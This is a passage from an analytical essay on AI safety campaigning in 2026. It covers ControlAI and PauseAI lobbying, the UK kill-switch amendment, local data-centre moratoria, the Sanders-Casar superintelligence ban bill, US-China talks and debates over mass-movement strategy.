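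An earlier proposal by Sobel might fit the government's preference for narrower measures. In March 2026 he and 11 other MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm to human life, national security or critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* argues that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared.

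ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February a minister told the Lords that Britain was promoting safety standards and transparency through the G7, the G20, the United Nations and other bodies (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*). Campaigners had put the subject on the agenda, but the minister described work that Britain was already doing.

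PauseAI UK's letters give it a reason to return to the politicians who sign them and seek further action, which a one-day march would not. Sixty-three politicians signed its August 2025 letter to Google DeepMind about the company's broken safety commitments. That December, the group proposed and helped to organise a debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects but cannot pass laws. It sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches, and several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. It then planned to approach the same MPs about amendments to the cyber security bill.

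### Lobbying in Washington

PauseAI US, which operates independently of the British group, brought volunteers from across the country to Washington in April 2026. They attended a lobbying workshop, visited congressional offices and protested at the Capitol. The organising director arranged meetings for at least sixty people, mostly with staff rather than members of Congress.

The volunteers asked each office for a public statement on the risk of extinction and for support for a global treaty halting the most advanced AI development. They also made the smaller request that offices support the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Companies would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke its rules (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 the bill had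 two cosponsors and was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, which had received it the previous September. The visits had produced no visible movement on the bill, though two months is too short to judge the lobbying.

A volunteer who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the meetings went fairly well but found the staff hard to read, since politeness is part of their job. The volunteer visited only the offices of Democratic representatives, who had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. Lobbying by constituents is generally limited in this way, because volunteers can press only the politicians who represent them.

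One speaker at the workshop said a congressional staff member had asked him whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". He replied that pausing alone would be foolish and that the United States should negotiate, as it had in the Cold War. By his account, this made the staff member reconsider. Protesters can't answer an objection this way with a sign at a march. Another organiser said he followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it agreed to help.

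ControlAI has begun similar work in other countries. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in total by March 2026, plus more than 90 American congressional offices. The report also says that this work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The hearings may matter eventually, but like the British debates, they do not restrict any company.

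### Local opposition to data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres. These large buildings full of computers need land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In the United States, towns and counties usually decide what developers may build, so residents can fight a data centre without involving the federal government.

Residents of Peculiar, a small town near Kansas City, Missouri, won a local campaign against a developer's plan to build a large data centre there. In October 2024 the town's aldermen, or elected councillors, removed data centres from the land uses that its rules permit. The residents needed only a majority on a small board whose members lived nearby and depended on local votes. They did not have to change the company's mind or get a law through Congress. The decision applied to every company that might want to build a data centre in the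 town, although a future board could reverse it.

The harm was also easier to grasp than extinction. An alderman can understand a complaint about noise, water or electricity bills without ever having thought about superintelligence. The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 had similar advantages.

Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere had also passed temporary bans on new datacenters since August 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a March 2026 news report from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. At least 11 states were considering similar policies. A temporary ban, or moratorium, stops new approvals while officials decide what rules they want, so it may end with rules that let building resume.

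People who want to limit AI itself can win most local fights and still fail to prevent a data centre, because a company needs only one town to agree. Suppose a company considers five towns, each with an independent 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the company has about a 67 percent chance of finding a site. If it considers ten towns, its chance rises to about 89 percent.

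Refusing permits for data centres can delay a company and raise its costs, especially if whole states with spare electricity refuse to allow them. But residents and AI campaigners want different things. A developer may satisfy residents by paying for its own power supply or using less water, and neither makes the AI in the building any safer.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on 25 March 2026 in S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would pause data center construction across the country until national protections were in place, so a company refused by one town could not build in another. It would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without similar protections, including China. These measures answer the objection that construction would move elsewhere, but the bill needs a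 majority in Congress, where a few hundred determined residents have much less influence than they do in Peculiar.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 but did not publish it until 23 September, after the insiders' warnings. Sanders is an independent, and Casar is a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bill and its counterpart, Sobel's bill, to growing fears that powerful AI could escape human control.

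The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system would qualify if it had, or could easily gain, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only equal people.

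A second ban covers systems with any one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

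Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which is one of the six traits it lists. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes most regulation, but this is a fair criticism of the drafting. A legislator who would support a pause on stronger models might not vote to ban the ones that constituents use at work. The 1983 nuclear freeze resolution avoided this problem because it prohibited nothing, which is partly why it passed the House.

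Some staff at AI companies supported the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought catastrophe was the most likely result of the current course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, calling for a more measured approach.

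The bill, now S. 5493, has not passed either chamber and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar suggested replacing it in the next Congress with a "skinny bill" that would stop only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and said this might attract Republicans. The day before he first called for such a ban, the research group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

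A narrower demand has a reasonable precedent, since peace groups in the 1980s got further by opposing the MX missile than by seeking a complete nuclear freeze. But a narrower bill would have to define what it bans. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, according to Reason. AI already helps with much ordinary programming at AI companies, so Congress would need to decide how much help to allow.

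Possible 2028 presidential candidates have begun to compete over AI. Fortune reports that Maryland governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate it, and that California governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order changed policy, but it came only days after the insiders' warnings, so it is hard to credit to a long campaign.

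### Where international talks stand

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country or company may build. The United States and China agreed in the autumn to a dialogue on superintelligence and a military understanding, but neither includes inspections, penalties or limits on training.

President Trump's statements in September suggest that the talks have far to go. Four days before the agreement to open the dialogue, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright, according to Roll Call. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives urged the UN to act that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement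 with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would go well beyond what the two governments have announced.

British campaigners see another opportunity in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Sobel argues that AI safety must be part of that presidency. The chair can put superintelligence on the agenda, but the G20 works by consensus, so any member could block a strong statement, as happened in the UN talks on landmines in 1996. The letter to Burnham called instead for "a coalition of the willing". Canada used that approach on landmines, and it would have the same weakness here, because the United States and China could stay out.

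### Industry lobbying

AI companies have far more access to the British government than campaigners do. lgonza counted ministerial meetings in official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| Meetings with ministers about AI | Number |
|---|---|
| AI industry, all departments | At least 530 |
| AI industry, science and technology department | 314 |
| Google and Google DeepMind, science and technology department | 37 |
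| All groups outside the industry, science and technology department | 28 |
| ControlAI, all departments | About 1 |

Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta and Microsoft each used three. The figures leave out much of what in-house lobbyists do, because MPs and ministers' special advisers do not have to disclose their meetings in the same way.

These numbers don't show how much influence the companies had. Many of the meetings may have concerned investment or government contracts rather than safety rules, and some company leaders now want more regulation than President Trump does. ControlAI also chose to concentrate on ordinary MPs and peers, though it says it has briefed the prime minister's office. But the ministers who decide whether Sobel's bill gets time in Parliament hear from the industry every week.

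### Whether AI safety needs a mass movement

Supporters of ControlAI think a few skilled people can persuade legislators more efficiently than a large movement can. lgonza cites a Greenpeace campaign that collected pledges from 223,737 voters but generated only 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which it estimates led to 5 to 10 signatures. About half of its meetings produced a signature.

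PauseAI UK argues that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying and keep up pressure long enough to matter. The Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, is good evidence for this view. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition behind it. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI has collected signatures with much less effort, but they have not yet led to a law.

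Support among politicians can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network spent years building a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs, but the group had 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI has some protection because its signatures come from several parties. A movement with members in most constituencies could approach the new MPs soon after polling day, whereas three advisers would need months to meet them.

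The two methods can work together, and PauseAI does some of both, though some people who share its fears doubt its approach. The volunteer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute strongly favoured the Washington event but saw little sign that outsiders noticed the protest at the Capitol. The volunteer thought it mattered more for the participants, who became more committed to the cause. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year. Whether it reaches that target would be a better test of the volunteer's claim than the size of the crowd.

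Other critics object to PauseAI's attitude to technical safety research, which tries to make powerful AI follow human intentions. PauseAI US supports only some of this research, cautiously, and refuses to work with AI companies because it thinks they can too easily influence their partners. One critic replied that plenty of people will build advanced AI whether or not worried researchers help, so only an international agreement could stop it. Until there is one, the critic argued, discouraging anyone who might make the technology safer would be a terrible mistake. The volunteer answered that much safety research is worth doing, but that some work described as safety research, such as automating AI research, mostly makes AI more powerful.

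This argument matters to the campaign because employees of AI companies gave the warnings that got politicians' attention in September 2026, and many of the employees most worried about AI are safety researchers. A PauseAI US talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", although the group's workshop taught volunteers to be polite to congressional staff. Confrontation may push some researchers to resign and speak out, as Coxon did, but it could make others less willing to stand beside the protesters.

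PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, which is little for what it does, but in the spring of 2026 it had funding only until the end of June. Individual donors had given about £5,000, according to a later update. The group survived to hold its largest march in November, but a campaign that plans to press MPs for years needs funding that covers salaries for more than a few months at a time.
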